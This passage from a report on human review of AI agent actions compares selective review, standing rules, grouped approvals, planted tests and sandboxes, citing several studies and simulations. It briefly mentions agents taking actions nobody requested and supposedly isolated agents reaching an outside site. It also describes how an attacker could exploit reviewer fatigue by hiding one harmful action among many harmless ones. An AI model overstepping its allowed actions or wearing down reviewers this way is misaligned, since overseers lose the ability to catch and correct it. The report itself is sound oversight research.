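| Plans reviewed | Minutes per plan | Total hours | Visible harms flagged | Harms stopped |
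|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 3 | 500 | 50% | 24 |
| 2,000 with an irreversible step | 3 | 100 | 50% | 19 |
| The same 2,000 | 6 | 200 | 62.5% | 24 |
| The same 2,000 | 6 | 200 | 75% | 29 |

Selective review therefore prevents more harm if it gets the reviewer to flag more than 62.5% of visible harms. It may do so, because harmful plans make up 4% of the selected plans, compared with 1% of all plans, and people miss fewer dangers when dangers are more common. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who took about 16 seconds caught 45% of the forbidden requests, and a second group that took about 33 seconds caught 76%, although the second group also had much better information.

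In Yan's experiment, by contrast, cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not help people block more unrequested actions. In one version, a model handled eight of the 18 actions itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. People who saw only those ten requests blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, while people who saw all 18 blocked 60%. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody, and people probably approved some of the unrequested actions because they wanted them. Most were happy for the assistant to telephone the airport, for instance, though nobody had asked it to.

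The selection can also miss harmful plans. Yan tested software that uses descriptions of an agent's tools to sort them by consequence, such as deleting or spending. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. If a similar program missed 14% of the 80 harms in the irreversible plans, the reviewer in the last row of the table would stop about 25 harms instead of 29, hardly more than by reading every plan. The test used deliberately difficult tool descriptions, so the loss might be smaller in practice.

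Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 50 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, until they catch only one in five dangerous actions. The test used 125 actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When all of them went to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when only the riskiest 72% of actions were sent. With a reviewer who starts to tire after ten cases, even the best policy let 56% of the dangerous actions through.

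The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue. If a cautious filter refers 88% of routine actions to a person who tires after 25 cases, an attacker who hides one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time. If the filter refers only 26% of routine actions, the attacker starts to succeed only at about 100 harmless actions. But Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so these results show only that reviewing less could catch more harmful actions. Detection did fall with load in Anthropic's experiment, but it started at only about 17%, far below the perfect attention that Turan assumes.

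### Standing rules and grouped approvals

In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who reviewed every action. This third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points fewer after adjustment.

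People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules themselves weren't the main problem. When asked, these people approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people without rules. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan didn't test this. Recruitment was also not fully random, because Yan added some participants to this group later to even up the numbers.

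Another approach is to put several actions into one request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that do this, including IsolateGPT, which bundles related actions, and ACE, which asks for a single decision on an abstract plan. Plan review also groups actions. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, about 10% of ten-action bundles contain at least one harmful action, so the reviewer has a reason to stay alert. But the reviewer must find the harmful action among nine harmless ones, and approving too quickly allows all ten. None of the experiments described here compared bundles with separate prompts for the same actions.

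Grouping actions also makes it harder to refuse just one of them. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. In the branch-cleaning job, a user should be able to reject the deletion on the server and keep the rest of the plan.

### Planted tests and sandboxes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that operators test their reviewers by occasionally inserting a known error into an agent's output. Each error a reviewer approves is direct evidence of weakened judgement. The software must keep the altered output from running even if a reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

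Planted tests add little work. A reviewer who sees ten plans a day and gets one planted danger a week would face about 50 in a year, enough to estimate a miss rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. The tests might also improve performance if reviewers learn the result immediately, as Wolfe and colleagues' participants did. One test a week is much less frequent than the bursts in that study, though, and its effect on alertness is untested.

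The same paper proposes moving reviewers between tasks and ensuring that they don't benefit from the work they review. A programmer working alone with an agent can't meet the second condition.

A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, needs no attention from a reviewer once it is set up. If the branch-cleaning agent works on a separate copy of the project and has no password for the shared server, it can't delete the three branches there, even if somebody carelessly approves a plan to do so. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and any job that requires network access breaks the isolation.

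In the survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment, such as a sandbox. That is reasonable as long as the sandbox contains the agent, but OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents reached Hugging Face. Some tasks also require changes outside the sandbox. An agent cleaning up the shared server must eventually have access to it, and somebody still has to read the list of branches then.
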